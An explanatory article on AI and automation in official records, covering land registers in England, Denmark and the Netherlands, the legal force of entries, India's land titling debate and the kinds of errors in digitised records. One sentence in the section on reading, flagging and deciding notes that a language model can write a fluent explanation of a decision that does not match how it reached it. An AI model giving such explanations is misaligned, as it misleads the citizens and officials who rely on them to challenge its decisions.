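# Challenging and correcting official records kept by AI

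## What official records do, and what AI now does to them

An authoritative record is one that officials, courts or the public must act on, or normally do. Common examples are land registers, which settle who owns a house, identity registers, which settle who counts as a citizen, and benefit lists, which settle who receives a pension. Officials once wrote every entry by hand. Software now copies information from documents into many of these records, marks entries as doubtful and decides some applications without an official's oversight. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI). An AI-kept record is an authoritative record whose entries AI makes, changes, flags or decides, wholly or partly.

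An invented case, with invented figures, illustrates how a wrong entry can harm someone. An English council paid for emergency repairs to 17 Mill Lane and recorded the £12,000 debt against the house. Years later, software reads the council's card index into a national register and misreads the 7 as a 1, which puts the debt against 11 Mill Lane. The owner of number 11 learns of it when her buyer's solicitor runs a search. The buyer's lender pulls out and the sale collapses. She loses the house she was about to buy, along with £3,000 in fees. She owes nothing but has to prove it, and the card she needs is in a council store.

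The record in this case is the whole register of such debts and restrictions. An entry is one statement in it, here the £12,000 against number 11. The keeper is the public body responsible for the record, whichever company wrote its software. The person affected is anyone who could lose out because an entry exists or is missing. Here that includes the owner of number 11, who had applied for nothing and did not know the entry existed. HM Land Registry, the government department that keeps the main land register of England and Wales, says in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) that errors in that register "can lead to significant legal, financial and personal issues" for owners.

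### Kinds of record

Deed recording is the filing of land documents in a public archive. When a house is sold, the buyer files the deed, and the archive proves that the deed was filed and when, but it doesn't establish who owns the land. The archive can contain forged deeds as well as genuine ones, and the next buyer has to work out who the owner is from the whole series of deeds. Most counties in the United States keep records of this kind.

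In title registration, the entry makes someone the owner, so a buyer can read the current entry and has much less need to study the deeds behind it. Lawyers often call the system Torrens title, after Robert Torrens, who introduced it in South Australia in 1858. HM Land Registry's register of title is a similar system, although countries differ in how firmly they uphold a mistaken entry.

A cadastre is an official map and list of land parcels. Denmark's has three parts: a register identifying each parcel by number and area, a map, and an archive of measurement sheets that fix the boundaries (EuroGeographics, *Danish cadastre*, 2025). It began as a way to help collect land taxes, according to Skrubbeltrang's paper for the International Federation of Surveyors. A cadastre need not settle ownership. Danish owners register their title in a separate book, the Tingbog. Until they do, the previous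 owner could sell or mortgage the property again (Bastholm and Andersen, *Danish digital land registration*, 2017).

An identity register records who a person is and the facts on which their legal standing depends, such as birth, parentage, nationality and death. Other public bodies consult it instead of making their own enquiries.

An entitlement roll lists the people who may draw a benefit or exercise a right. Pension lists, ration lists and voter rolls are entitlement rolls.

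### Reading, flagging and deciding

Keepers give software three different tasks, and a person who wants to contest an entry needs to know which of them went wrong.

When an AI system reads a document, it turns it into fields such as a name, an address, an amount and a date. The result looks the same as an entry typed by a clerk, so nobody looking at the entry for 11 Mill Lane could tell that the system had misread a digit.

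Flagging means comparing entries or applications with other data and marking those that do not fit. A flag alone does not change the record. Its effect on a person depends on the officials who receive it. They may ignore it, make a phone call, or require everyone flagged to prove their case again, as election officials did with the voter roll in the Indian state of West Bengal.

Some software accepts or refuses applications and changes the record when it accepts one, without an official looking at the individual case. One system can also pass information to another. If the first system misreads something, the second may refuse the application even though it is working as its designers intended.

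The other important distinction is between fixed rules and learned models. Programmers write fixed rules line by line, such as a rule that rejects an application if the name on it differs from the name on the register. A learned model derives its conditions from past data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) further divides learned systems by what they allow officials and citizens to do. Experts can inspect some of them, such as the statistical formula that scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Others are opaque even to experts. General-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, are also opaque, and an outside company has usually trained them, which spreads responsibility among several organisations. Agentic systems also take a series of actions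 by themselves.

A person refused under a fixed rule can find out why, because an expert can trace the refusal to the rule. When an opaque model makes the decision, the available explanations are approximations made afterwards, and Rystrøm and colleagues give this as one reason citizens struggle to challenge such decisions. A language model can also write a fluent explanation of its decision that does not match how it reached that decision.

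Fixed rules don't guarantee a right answer, though. The platforms that decide eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California are fixed-rule systems. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, Rystrøm and colleagues attribute these platforms' failures mainly to rules that programmers had coded wrongly or that distorted the policy. A correctly coded rule can also do harm. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment may disadvantage women on maternity leave, they write. Thousands of such rules together can be more than any official can follow.

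Labels do little to distinguish learned models from fixed rules. Scholars disagree on whether fixed rules count as AI, and the UK government, in its policy on algorithmic transparency, deliberately uses "algorithmic tool" as a broad term for AI, statistical modelling and complex algorithms. It is more useful to reserve "AI" for learned models, call fixed rules "automation", and ask which each system is.

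### HM Land Registry

The register of title for England and Wales holds more than 27 million titles and covers over 90% of the land. In the year to March 2026, HM Land Registry processed 4.6 million changes to it, including 4.2 million updates to existing titles. The department uses both automation and AI, but so far for different tasks and mostly on different records.

Automation allows the register of title to change without a human decision. For some transactions, a caseworker used to check every deed, but by the time of HM Land Registry's *Digital applications* (2021), software could update the register within seconds of the application. HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) gives the removal of a dead owner's name as an example of a fully automated change, and reports that the department automated 30,000 more applications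 concerning charges (mortgages and other debts secured on land) in the previous financial year. The department has since automated applications to sever a joint tenancy, which splits joint ownership into separate shares. HM Land Registry's strategy (November 2025) puts near-instant updates at about a million a year, which would be a little over a fifth of the current total.

A program called the Application Processing engine does much of this work. It checks parts of an application against the register, much as caseworkers do, according to HM Land Registry's *Fast, efficient, resilient land registration* (2023). The department calls this automation, and its descriptions are consistent with a program that follows fixed rules.

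HM Land Registry's *Submit an application to change the Land Register* is a guide to a new service that receives applications from the software used by conveyancers, the lawyers who handle property sales. Names must match exactly, and an application that fails a check does not reach the day list, the list of accepted applications. For certain checks, the applicant can ask for a bypass and give one of three reasons: she disagrees with the register, the registry's own data is wrong or out of date, or the rules do not cover her case. This option matters because, without it, an application with an owner's correct name would fail a check against a register that had misspelt it.

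Automation of this kind also depends on trusting the data applicants submit. HM Land Registry (2022) wrote that full automation would require digital applications, a processing engine, a machine-readable register, and enough trust in applicants' data to stop checking it by hand. It was then testing a system in which conveyancers confirmed their own data. It also described nearly 60% of its data as machine-readable, but three years later it wrote that most of its data was not "machine interpretable". The two statements may rest on different tests, but the later one suggests that the register itself limits automation more than the software does.

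HM Land Registry uses AI mainly for another record, the Local Land Charges Register. This register lists restrictions and obligations that bind a property, such as tree preservation orders and planning conditions, but does not determine who owns it. Local councils used to keep 331 separate registers, which HM Land Registry is merging into one. By March 2026, it had brought in more than 9 million of the over 25 million charges, from 147 councils, and its AI models had processed over 10 million images of council records.

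HM Land Registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes a reading tool that combines an enhanced character recognition engine, a large language model and several purpose-built models, with controls meant to stop it from inventing information. One member of staff runs the tool and a separate quality team cross-checks the output. The London borough of Newham came first. The department had expected the work to take 20 people three months, but four people finished it in four weeks, or about 16 person-weeks instead of 260. The larger figure is a forecast, not a trial result, but even if it was much too high, the tool would still have saved labour.

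Every batch of Newham's data passed its quality assessment at the first attempt, and by March 2026, after work on two more councils, HM Land Registry reported no failures of quality or completeness. It also said that confusions such as a letter O for a zero no longer happened, so the published results report no error like the misread digit at Mill Lane. Handwriting and poor scans remained difficult. At an invented error rate of one record in 10,000, a register of 25 million records would contain 2,500 wrong entries, each attached to somebody's property.

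Since January 2026, staff throughout the department have had a second AI system, the AI Assistant, which finds answers in the department's practice guidance in half the time of an ordinary search. It makes no entries in the records, but a caseworker who relies on a bad answer may make a wrong entry. A separate service answers more than 90% of the roughly 22 million requests for guaranteed property information each year. It uses ordinary automation, not AI, and gives out what the registers already contain, including any mistakes.

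Automated title changes and AI reading will probably not stay separate. HM Land Registry intends to automate many simple changes by 2030, including remortgages and straightforward sales of registered property, and almost all simple changes by 2035. By then it also expects to be automating more complex cases, with experts checking quality and making decisions. Its planned methods include "artificial intelligence (AI) driven automation". Its 2026/27 business plan (HM Land Registry, 2026) includes automating residential mortgage applications, a new tool to read and check more of the information that applicants send in, and an automated process for turning old handwritten deeds into structured data. Once a learned model reads a deed and fixed rules act on its output, someone contesting the result will have to ask about both the model and the rules.

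### Denmark

Denmark automated its land registration earlier and further. Starting in 2007, it moved the work from 82 local courts to a single Court of Land Registration. It also scanned 75 million sheets of paper, and began digital registration on 8 September 2009. Bastholm and Andersen report that software handled about 88% of cases by 2017. The Danish Court of Land Registration's *Digitalisation of Justice* (2021) puts the share at up to 90%, and reports more than 200 automatic controls and as many as 2.5 million digital documents a year.

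These controls appear to have been fixed rules. In 2021 the court was still considering "robots" for future use. This software would prompt staff to explain legal terms, store their answers and gradually take over part of the legal review. The court had concluded that the review was most needed for documents with a lot of text and for applicants who write something other than what the system expects. Parliament had considered dropping the review for marriage contracts but decided to keep it. The court also acknowledged that nothing could replace the system if it broke down, though it reported no significant crash since 2009.

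Both countries reserve their experts for difficult applications, so more and more of the simple ones go through without anyone seeing them. When an entry made this way is wrong, there may be no official who remembers the case or can explain why it went through. The person affected, like the owner of 11 Mill Lane, then needs to know who can reopen the entry, what proof they will ask for, and who pays for what she has lost in the meantime.

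## How much a record should settle

In the invented case of 11 Mill Lane, software attached a neighbour's £12,000 debt to the wrong house. What the owner has to do depends on how much weight the law gives the entry. If the register were only a file of council papers, the entry would show only that the council had filed a card, and a court would weigh the card with the other evidence. If the law presumed entries to be correct, she would have to pay unless she could prove that the debt belonged to number 17. If entries were conclusive, she would owe the money until somebody changed the register, even after everyone agreed that the software had misread a digit.

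### From filed evidence to a conclusive entry

Records vary in how much they settle. Filed evidence, the kind that deed recording provides, settles the least. A rebuttable presumption settles more because it shifts the burden of proof, so a court accepts the entry until the other side shows that it is wrong. A conclusive entry settles the most because the law treats it as true even if the other side can prove that it is wrong.

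The same entry can have different force for different people. Many laws make an entry conclusive in favour of a later buyer who relied on it, but let the true owner disprove it against someone registered by mistake. An entry's force can also depend on the question. In England and Wales, the register of title is close to conclusive about who owns a house, but its plan normally shows only the general line of the boundary.

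### One house, two buyers

An invented example shows how the systems differ. Anna sells her house to Ben, who pays and takes a signed deed but doesn't register it. A month later Anna sells the same house to Clara and disappears with both payments. Ben and Clara can each sue Anna if they find her, but only one of them can have the house.

Under the old common law rule, Ben would win, because Anna had nothing left to sell to Clara. That rule gave Clara no way to protect herself against an unregistered deed. American states therefore passed three types of recording statute, all of which penalise a buyer who fails to register.

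North Carolina has a race statute, so called because buyers race to the register office. Under the General Assembly's *G.S. 47-18*, a deed counts against later paying buyers only once it is registered, and the order of registration decides who has priority. Clara wins if she registers first, even if Ben had told her about his purchase. In *Maddox v. Arp* (1894), Chief Justice Shepherd of the state's supreme court held that actual notice of an earlier unregistered contract could not affect a later buyer who had registered, unless there was fraud. When the legislature introduced the rule in 1885, it let people with older unregistered deeds keep their land against a later buyer if they were living on it or if the buyer knew of their deed.

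Under a notice statute, Clara wins if, when she bought, she neither knew of Ben's deed nor had reason to suspect it, even if Ben then registers before her. If Ben had already moved in, she would probably lose, since the law expects a buyer to ask the people living in a house what right they have to be there. Under a race-notice statute, Clara must have bought without notice and must also register before Ben.

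Robert Torrens, a former collector of customs, designed South Australia's system of 1858 to get rid of the chain of deeds. He complained that every title depended on all the earlier ones, so one bad deed could invalidate a century of honest sales. Under his Act, officials examined the old deeds once, when an owner applied to bring land into the system. They advertised the application so that rival claimants could lodge a caveat, a note of their claim that held up the process, and then issued a certificate of title. Land that the Crown granted after the Act came under it automatically. Once land was in the system, a signed transfer did not change its ownership until the registrar entered it. The Act made exceptions, above all for fraud, and set up an assurance fund for people who lost land through the new system.

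Ben, who never registered his deed, would therefore have only a claim against Anna, and Clara would become the owner once she registered. Under Torrens statutes, a buyer's knowledge of an unregistered claim is generally not fraud in itself. Ben could have protected himself by lodging a caveat.

German law reaches the same result in a different way. Ownership of land passes only when the parties have agreed on the transfer and the local court has entered it in the land register. Anna was still the owner when she sold to Clara, so Clara gets good title by registering, normally even if she knew of the first sale. A court can hold Clara liable if she and Anna set out together to cheat Ben. German buyers usually guard against a second sale with a priority notice, a register entry that protects the buyer's claim until the transfer is complete.

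| System | Clara did not know of Ben and registers first | Clara knew of Ben and registers first | Clara did not know of Ben, but Ben registers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race statute | Clara | Clara, unless there was fraud | Ben |
| Notice statute | Clara | Ben | Clara |
| Race-notice statute | Clara | Ben | Ben |
| Torrens title | Clara | Clara, unless there was fraud | Ben |
| German land register | Clara | Clara, unless she conspired against Ben | Ben |

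In a double sale, then, the same buyer wins under the Torrens and German registers as under a race statute, although a North Carolina archive guarantees far less than either register. The difference appears when an entry is wrong. Suppose Anna had severe dementia when she signed, so the law treats her sale to Ben as void, but Ben registered it anyway.

Under section 891 of the German Civil Code, the person named in the register is presumed to hold the right. Anna's guardian can rebut that presumption by proving that she could not have understood the sale, and Ben must then agree to a correction. If Ben has already sold to Clara, section 892 treats the register as correct for anyone who acquires a right by a transaction, unless the register contained an objection entry or that person knew it was wrong. Lawyers call this the register's public faith. Carelessness does not count against Clara,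 so Anna loses the house. An heir of Ben's would not be protected, because inheriting is not a transaction.

In a deed recording system, a void deed stays void no matter how many times it is recorded. Clara would have to give the house back even if she had searched the archive perfectly, because no archive shows a seller's state of mind. Most Torrens jurisdictions would go further than Germany and protect Ben himself from the day he registered, provided he had acted honestly.

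### Wake County

Deed recording lets the true owner prove an entry wrong, but doing so can be slow and expensive. In 2024 a stranger filed a deed that claimed to transfer a $4 million house in Raleigh, North Carolina, to a trust she managed. According to *Woman charged in case of deed to $4M Raleigh home switched* (Wilson, 2024), the owner, Craig Adams, found out when she asked the company managing his gated community for gate access. He proved to the Wake County register of deeds that the house was his. The office accepted that the deed was fraudulent and alerted the tax office and the sheriff, but left the deed on record.

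In its statement to Wilson, the office said that state law required it to register documents immediately but not to check whether a deed was valid or a notary genuine. It was handling more than 500 documents a day and could not remove a recorded deed without a court order. The statutes support this account. North Carolina's *G.S. 161-14* requires the register to mark each document with the day and hour and record documents in the precise order in which people present them, and *G.S. 47-14* excuses the register from inquiring into legal sufficiency. These duties suit a race statute, because an official who set one deed aside to investigate it could change which of two buyers owned the house.

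The Wake County Register of Deeds' *Indexing Standards and Consolidated Real Property Index* provides for correcting any indexing error that someone reports. A court clerk can also order a register to make a faulty copy match the original document, under a section that appears in Justia's *2018 North Carolina General Statutes* (2018). Neither power helped Adams, because an error in a deed recording system is a mismatch between the record and the document, and the archive held an accurate copy of a false deed.

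Adams remained the owner, since a stranger cannot convey a house she does not own, but he still had to clear the record. The first lawyer he asked quoted about $8,000. WRE News, a trade publication, reported that about five months after his trouble began, a judge ruled that the deed was a fraud and ordered the woman to pay his legal fees. Even then, Adams said there was "quite a bit of work" left to get the deed marked as fraudulent, according to NewsNation's *Woman allegedly files false deed on North Carolina dentist's home*. The county's free alert service had not warned him because it looks for an owner's name, and the deed did not list him as a party.

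A criminal conviction does not correct the record either. In WSOC-TV's *'We need to stop this'* (2026), Tammy Legette of Charlotte described how a relative doctored a deed to take sole ownership of a house that several heirs should have shared. The relative pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the deed's notarization. Legette said victims still had to pay a lawyer to "quiet" the title, which means getting a court to settle who owns the property.

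These cases are often told as arguments for stronger registers, but they also show how a weak register can protect an owner. The false deed caused Adams months of trouble, but if the same unchecked entry had been conclusive, an innocent person who bought from the stranger might have been able to keep Adams's house.

### The case for conclusive records

Supporters of conclusive records argue that the law should let buyers rely on the register even when it is wrong, and compensate whoever loses as a result. In their view, buyers and lenders need reliable information before they commit money, but searching old documents is costly and every new buyer has to repeat the search. A public body can check ownership more cheaply than a series of private searchers, and it can pay the compensation when the register is wrong.

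Searching the records is costly. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, buyers' title searches go back 12 to 30 years, according to an editorial in the Free Press Journal. But buyers don't have to bear that cost alone. American title insurers search the records, often using their own private indexes, and cover the buyer against defects they miss. Arruñada and Garoupa (2001), in *The choice of titling system in land*, found that such private title assurance makes deed recording compare more favorably with registration. However, insurance doesn't remove a false deed from the archive or protect owners without a policy.

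Buyers need something to rely on, but when information is imperfect, the law can't fully protect both the earlier owner and the later one. Baird and Jackson (1984) put this difficulty at the centre of the subject in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Transfer of Property*. Section 892, for example, protects Clara at Anna's expense. Supporters can reply that most people are buyers at one time and owners at another, and gain overall from a system in which sales are quick and safe. That may be true of people who move house often, but the argument is less convincing for a farmer who inherited a field and will never sell it.

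The need to rely on a register also does not justify making it fully conclusive. It justifies protecting someone who paid for land because of what the register showed, but not someone who relied on nothing and benefits from a mistake. German law makes this distinction. At Mill Lane, nobody had lent money or bought anything because of the £12,000 entry, so making it conclusive against the owner would not protect anyone who had relied on it.

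Arruñada's *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent* gives a further reason for care. Property rights bind everybody and change only with the holder's consent. This makes them secure, but it makes transfers costly when several people hold rights in the same land. Arruñada describes deed recording with title insurance and the registration of rights as different ways to reduce the cost of gathering consent. If that is what a register is for, the registrar's most important check is whether the person about to lose a right has agreed to it.

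Whether it is cheaper for a public body to do the checking depends on how much the first check costs. In the later version of their paper, Arruñada and Garoupa conclude that registration is more efficient than recording when the fall in expected losses of land balances the higher cost of initial registration. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first registration of a £300,000 house costs £1,000 more than recording its deed. Under deed recording, a buyer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the house to an older claim, an expected loss of £150. Registration cuts the chance to 1 in 20,000, or an expected loss of £15. This saves £135 a sale, which covers the extra £1,000 by the eighth sale. If each buyer also saves £200 on searching, the savings cover it by the third. If a farm passes from parent to child instead of being sold, the savings may never cover the extra cost of registering it.

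The sum must include the losses of owners like Anna, who lose land because the register protects somebody else. Leaving them out would count as a saving a loss that the register had only moved from the buyer to the owner. The sum also helps explain why South Australia was a good place to start. British settlement there was only about two decades old in 1858, so the chains of deeds were short and the first check was comparatively cheap.

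The promise to pay the loser is the easiest premise to write into a statute, but it is among the hardest to keep. Keeping it requires a fund that can cover the claims, and a household that loses its home may want the home back rather than its market price. But without payment, the other premises would amount to an argument for making a few owners bear losses for everyone else's convenience.

The argument works best where land changes hands often, the old records are good, and the law reserves the strongest protection for people who relied on the register when they bought. The places where governments most want conclusive titles don't always meet these conditions.

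### India's dispute

India has argued over these premises for more than a decade. Its Registration Act records transactions without guaranteeing that the seller owned the land, and its other records don't settle ownership either. In Maharashtra, the main document for rural land is the 7/12 extract, or *satbara*, and towns use a property card. Both indicate possession, but neither is final proof of ownership, according to the Free Press Journal. People in a dispute have to go to a civil court. Shinde (2026) remarks in *Who Decides Who Owns Land?* that a farmer will probably say the land in his extract is really his, while a court will be more careful.

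India's constitution leaves land records to the states but lets both Parliament and the states legislate on registration and the transfer of property. The central government has therefore offered model laws. It drafted a Model Land Titling Bill in 2011, The Wire reported, and its policy institute, NITI Aayog, later produced a model act. Both aim to establish conclusive titles. PRS Legislative Research explains that under such titles, the government guarantees ownership and pays compensation if a dispute arises.

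The records may not be ready to carry such a guarantee. According to figures collected by PRS Legislative Research, by September 2017 officials had computerised 86% of land records but had verified only 39% of the spatial data and completed a survey or resurvey in 9% of villages. Work has continued since, so these figures are not current, but they show that computerising a record is much easier than checking it. If an old, unverified entry contained a clerk's mistake, a conclusive title based on it would make the wrong person the legal owner.

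Andhra Pradesh passed a land titling act in 2022 but, after a change of government, repealed it with effect from 31 July 2024. Brahmaji (2026), in *Andhra Pradesh's land reforms*, sets out the new government's reasons. Entries in the title register were to be conclusive evidence, so an owner could struggle to establish ownership if an entry was wrong. The title registration officer had wide powers, and the act lacked safeguards in the NITI Aayog model, including an independent land dispute resolution officer and an appellate tribunal. The government also feared that official scrutiny of transfers would cause delays and give officials too much discretion.

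Only some of these objections apply to conclusive titles in general. A better act could have included an independent officer and a tribunal. The danger of a wrong conclusive entry would remain under any act, and it grows with the number of entries that are wrong at the start. Andhra Pradesh is now resurveying land across the state and linking its revenue, survey and registration databases. Doing this first is reasonable even if the eventual goal is conclusive titles.

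Maharashtra is trying again to pass a land titling law. BloombergQuint's *Buying Land In Maharashtra May Soon Become Less Of A Headache* reported that the state's cabinet approved a draft bill in June 2019. Under the newer plan, an independent authority would verify records and issue final ownership certificates. A title dispute resolution officer and a land titling tribunal would handle disputes instead of the civil courts, and people who lost money through a defective certificate could claim compensation, according to the Free Press Journal. On paper, this addresses the complaint about missing safeguards in Andhra Pradesh. The government would start in selected areas, which would give officials a chance to find out how bad the records are.

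It would also move ownership disputes out of the ordinary courts. The Free Press Journal editorial puts land and property at nearly 66% of India's civil suits, which explains the appeal of a separate tribunal. But a tribunal would still have to hear evidence on inheritance, boundaries and old sales. Conclusive certificates might also lead people to start many of those disputes sooner, since anyone with a claim would have a strong reason to raise it before the certificate became final.

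The government first aimed for the monsoon session of 2026, but its revenue minister, Chandrashekhar Bawankule, later announced a bill for the winter session, as Deccan Chronicle's *Ownership Issues* reported. The Hitavada's *27 Bills on Winter Session agenda* (2026) lists a Maharashtra Land Ownership Rights Bill among the measures legislators were expected to take up in the session opening on 7 December 2026. The article's short description of the bill mentions a system for registering ownership rights but not conclusive titles, a tribunal or compensation, so the final terms may differ from the earlier plan. If the legislature passes the bill, it will still need the President's assent, which the Free Press Journal expects to take a few more months.

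### Entries that nobody examined

The case for treating an entry as conclusive assumes that somebody competent checked it, so it is an open question whether an entry made by software alone should have the same force as one a registrar approved. In an invented example, an applicant tells an automated service that follows fixed rules that a co-owner, Maria Jones, has died, and asks for her to be removed from the register. The applicant supplies the death certificate of a different Maria Jones. Because the names match exactly, the software removes the living woman. The remaining owner then sells the house to a buyer who doesn't know about the mistake.

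One answer is that the entry must have the same force as one made by a caseworker. The buyer sees one name in the register and can't tell whether a caseworker or a program put it there. If the difference mattered in law, every careful buyer would have to find out how each past entry was made, which is the kind of search that title registration was meant to abolish. A registrar's approval also isn't always worth much more, since a caseworker who compares a certificate with a register may make the same mistake, and a program at least applies its rules to every application alike. On this view, the keeper should pay Maria Jones for the loss because it chose to automate and saves money by doing so.

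The opposite answer is that an unexamined entry should be evidence or at most a presumption, so Maria Jones should be able to recover her share of the house. When entries are conclusive, an owner gives up the right to prove the truth against a later buyer, and in return a public body checks before it changes the register. If the body stops checking, the owner loses that protection but still can't prove the truth against the buyer. North Carolina is consistent because its registers accept deeds without examining their validity, and its law gives the resulting entries priority by time but does not let them turn a stranger into an owner.

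Both answers should depend on whether the check covered the facts that could take away someone's right, above all the consent of a living owner, and not on whether a person or a program carried out the check. In this case the important fact was whether the right person had died. A fixed rule that compares two names tests only whether they match, and a learned model might copy every word of the certificate correctly and still miss that fact.

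The reply about buyers is strong, but applies only once there is a buyer. Until then, nobody has relied on the entry, and the law can treat it as a presumption that Maria Jones may rebut. A keeper could also write to the person about to lose a right and wait a fixed period before making the entry conclusive, which would slow some sales. Or it could mark the entry in the register as one that nobody had examined. England and Wales already grade titles in a comparable way. An owner with weak documents may get a "possessory" or "qualified" title instead of an "absolute" one, and a buyer can see the grade before paying. Lenders would probably be warier of houses with such a mark, and keepers would have to decide which applications were worth a caseworker's time.

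## How entries come to be wrong

An entry is wrong when it doesn't contain what it should, and what it should contain depends on the record. An entry in a title register should name the person who holds the legal right. A date of birth in an identity register should match the day the person was born, and an entry on a pension list should match the result of applying the eligibility rules to the pensioner's circumstances.

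The same name can be right in one record and wrong in another. A widow in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, might farm a field that legally belongs to her brother-in-law. According to The Jharkhand Story, a regional news site, the state's revenue record shows who physically possesses land and is used for taxation, not to decide title. The revenue record may correctly name the widow, although her name would be an error in a title register.

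Singh, who used to run the land department in the neighbouring state of Bihar, suggests testing any serious land problem by comparing the record, the map and the person in possession (*The missing grammar of land governance*, 2026). A mismatch needs investigating, but it doesn't establish which of the three is wrong. For example, someone who occupies land without an entry in the record could be a trespasser or an heir who never registered.

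Software can also work to the wrong standard. Most deep-learning models that draw land boundaries from aerial images detect only visible ones, according to GIM International's *Accelerating cadastral mapping with CadastreVision and CadNet*. Such a model could trace every hedge perfectly and still miss a boundary that two sisters drew only on paper when they divided a field.

### Six kinds of error

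An inherited error was already in the source when someone copied it. Singh points out that an inaccurate paper entry remains inaccurate after scanning. In the Jharkhand High Court's *Ram Prakash Bhagat v. The State of Jharkhand* (2026), a landholder complained that an older survey had recorded his family's land correctly but the current survey named somebody else. If he is right, a perfect digital copy of the current survey would still be wrong. Better software for reading the current survey can't fix the error, because the proof is in the older one.

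A misreading is an error in copying a correct source, as when software read 17 Mill Lane as 11 Mill Lane. Misreadings are usually the easiest errors to prove, since anyone can compare the entry with the original if the record keeper still has it.

A wrong match attaches accurate information to the wrong person or parcel. For example, one Maria Jones was removed from the register because of another's death certificate. Bhagat's petition lists his land as plots 677 and 678 in the older survey and 716 and 717 in the current one. A program that linked the two surveys by plot number alone could record somebody else's land as his.

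Sometimes the data and the match are both correct but the rule misstates the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a fixed rule to claim back welfare payments. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. If the person did not supply payslips, the software took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. In a hypothetical case, a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The software divides $13,000 by 26 and assumes she earned $500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It then calculates a debt she doesn't owe. Checking her tax record would not expose the error, because the tax record is accurate.

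A stale entry was right when someone made it but has since become wrong. A farmer dies, her children go on working the land, and the register still names her ten years later. Maps also go stale when a river erodes a field or an owner divides a plot. A keeper who checks only new entries will miss these errors.

An omission is a missing entry. In *Anil Kumar Bajaj v. State of Jharkhand*, a landowner asked the court to have his and his father's land, already in the paper register, shown online. A February petition before the Jharkhand High Court (2026) also sought an online entry. Singh describes public land that is also missing from the digital map until a project needs it. Omissions are hard to find because there is no odd-looking entry to notice, and a buyer may be reassured when a search returns nothing.

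These kinds can combine, and fraud can lie behind several of them, since software that reads a forged deed correctly inherits the lie.

### Errors about place

Many land maps now serve a different purpose from the one they were made for. Napoleon's government began a parcel-by-parcel cadastre in France in 1807 to share out the land tax more fairly. Surveyors drew each parcel, and assessors estimated its income from its size, use and quality. The method spread to countries under French rule, including the Netherlands, whose cadastre started in 1832.

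A small boundary error hardly matters for tax. If one side of a square one-hectare field is half a metre out along its whole length, the area changes by 50 square metres, or 0.5%. But the same error matters a great deal to a neighbour who wants to build a garage against the boundary.

Whether a gap between a fence and the line on the register's plan counts as an error depends on the boundary rule. Under a general boundary rule, as in England and Wales, the plan shows roughly where the line runs, and its exact position depends on other evidence, such as old deeds and physical features. If a fence stands 40 centimetres from the line on the plan, the fence and the plan may both be acceptable. Under a fixed boundary rule, a surveyor's measurements or markers define the line, so another surveyor can find it again after someone removes the fence. The same gap would then mean that either the fence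 is in the wrong place or a surveyor made a mistake. Fixed boundaries give neighbours more certainty but cost more to survey.

A resurvey can unsettle neighbours who had no dispute. For example, a new map might move the line between two gardens by 40 centimetres along a length of 30 metres, adding 12 square metres to one owner's recorded area and taking the same amount from the other's. If the surveyors have only located the original line more accurately, neither owner has legally gained or lost land. If they followed the present fence instead, they may have recorded an encroachment as the boundary. The neighbours can't judge whether the new map is wrong until they know which of these the surveyors were trying to do.

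Bhagat's case has a discrepancy of this sort as well as the disputed name. The land measured 0.11 acres in the older survey and 0.10 in the current one, a difference of about 40 square metres.

### The Dutch map

Kadaster, the Dutch land registry, is using AI to redraw its national map from surveyors' original measurements. In *Rebuilding the Cadastral Map of The Netherlands* (2021), Franken, Florijn and colleagues put the standard deviation of boundaries on the existing map at about 20 centimetres in towns and 40 in the countryside. This is partly because of scale, since a pen line 0.2 millimetres wide on a 1:2000 map covers 40 centimetres of ground.

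The map kept by Kadaster, the Dutch land registry, was good enough as an index to the registry's parcels. Then Kadaster published it as open data, and the number of users grew tenfold. Tierolff (2024), who chairs Kadaster's executive board, writes that these users assume they can take exact measurements from the map, when only surveyors can provide them. Kadaster has added a label to each boundary showing how accurate that boundary is.

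The better evidence is in more than 5 million field sketches, many of them handwritten. Surveyors drew the lines roughly, not to scale, and wrote the distances beside them. Software therefore has to find the lines and numbers, read the numbers, and work out which two points each number refers to before it can redraw a sketch to scale and place it on the map.

Franken and colleagues, who worked for Kadaster and its contractors, combined learned models with fixed procedures to do this. They measured several steps with an F-score, which combines the share of the software's findings that were correct with the share of real items it found. A perfect score is 1.

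| Step | Type of software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the lines | Learned model | F-score 0.84 |
| Finding the measurements | Learned model | F-score 0.85 |
| Reading the measurements and parcel numbers | Learned model, using a dataset of 550,000 labelled examples | F-score 0.88 |
| Finding the point where a measurement starts | Fixed procedure | About 80% correct (informal estimate) |
| Placing the sketch on the map | Fixed procedure | 52% correct in rural areas, 87% in urban areas |

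Mistakes in one step cause mistakes in the next. Treating the scores for finding and reading a measurement as simple success rates, and assuming that the steps fail independently, gives a rough estimate that 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 60%, of measurements would have the right value and the right starting point. The designers therefore had a person correct the output of each step before the next one began. Sioux, one of the contractors, says that full automation wasn't feasible with the technology of the time, but that the combined method cut the work on a sketch from 90 minutes to 18. At that rate, 5 million sketches would take 1.5 million hours instead of 7.5 million. AI has improved a lot since 2021, so the scores are more useful for showing where errors arise than for estimating how many a new system would make.

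A second safeguard checks the measurements against each other. Suppose a surveyor wrote 40.20 metres from a corner to a post, 44.68 metres from the post to the next corner, and 84.88 metres for the whole side. If the software reads 44.68 as 14.68, the two parts add up to 54.88 metres, 30 metres short of the whole.

van den Heuvel, Lucassen and colleagues, in *Renewal of the Cadastral Map of The Netherlands, an iterative adjustment approach* (2022), describe how Kadaster does this on a large scale. The software looks for the positions that fit all the measurements best. In simplified form, it minimises r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂² + …, where each r is the gap between a measurement and the distance on the new map, and each σ is the error to expect in a measurement of that kind. Statistical tests then flag any measurement with a gap too large to be ordinary surveying error.

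The method works only where measurements overlap. If the surveyor had written only 44.68, nothing would contradict a reading of 14.68. A single sketch often has few overlapping measurements, so Kadaster links neighbouring sketches and tests them in groups of about 200.

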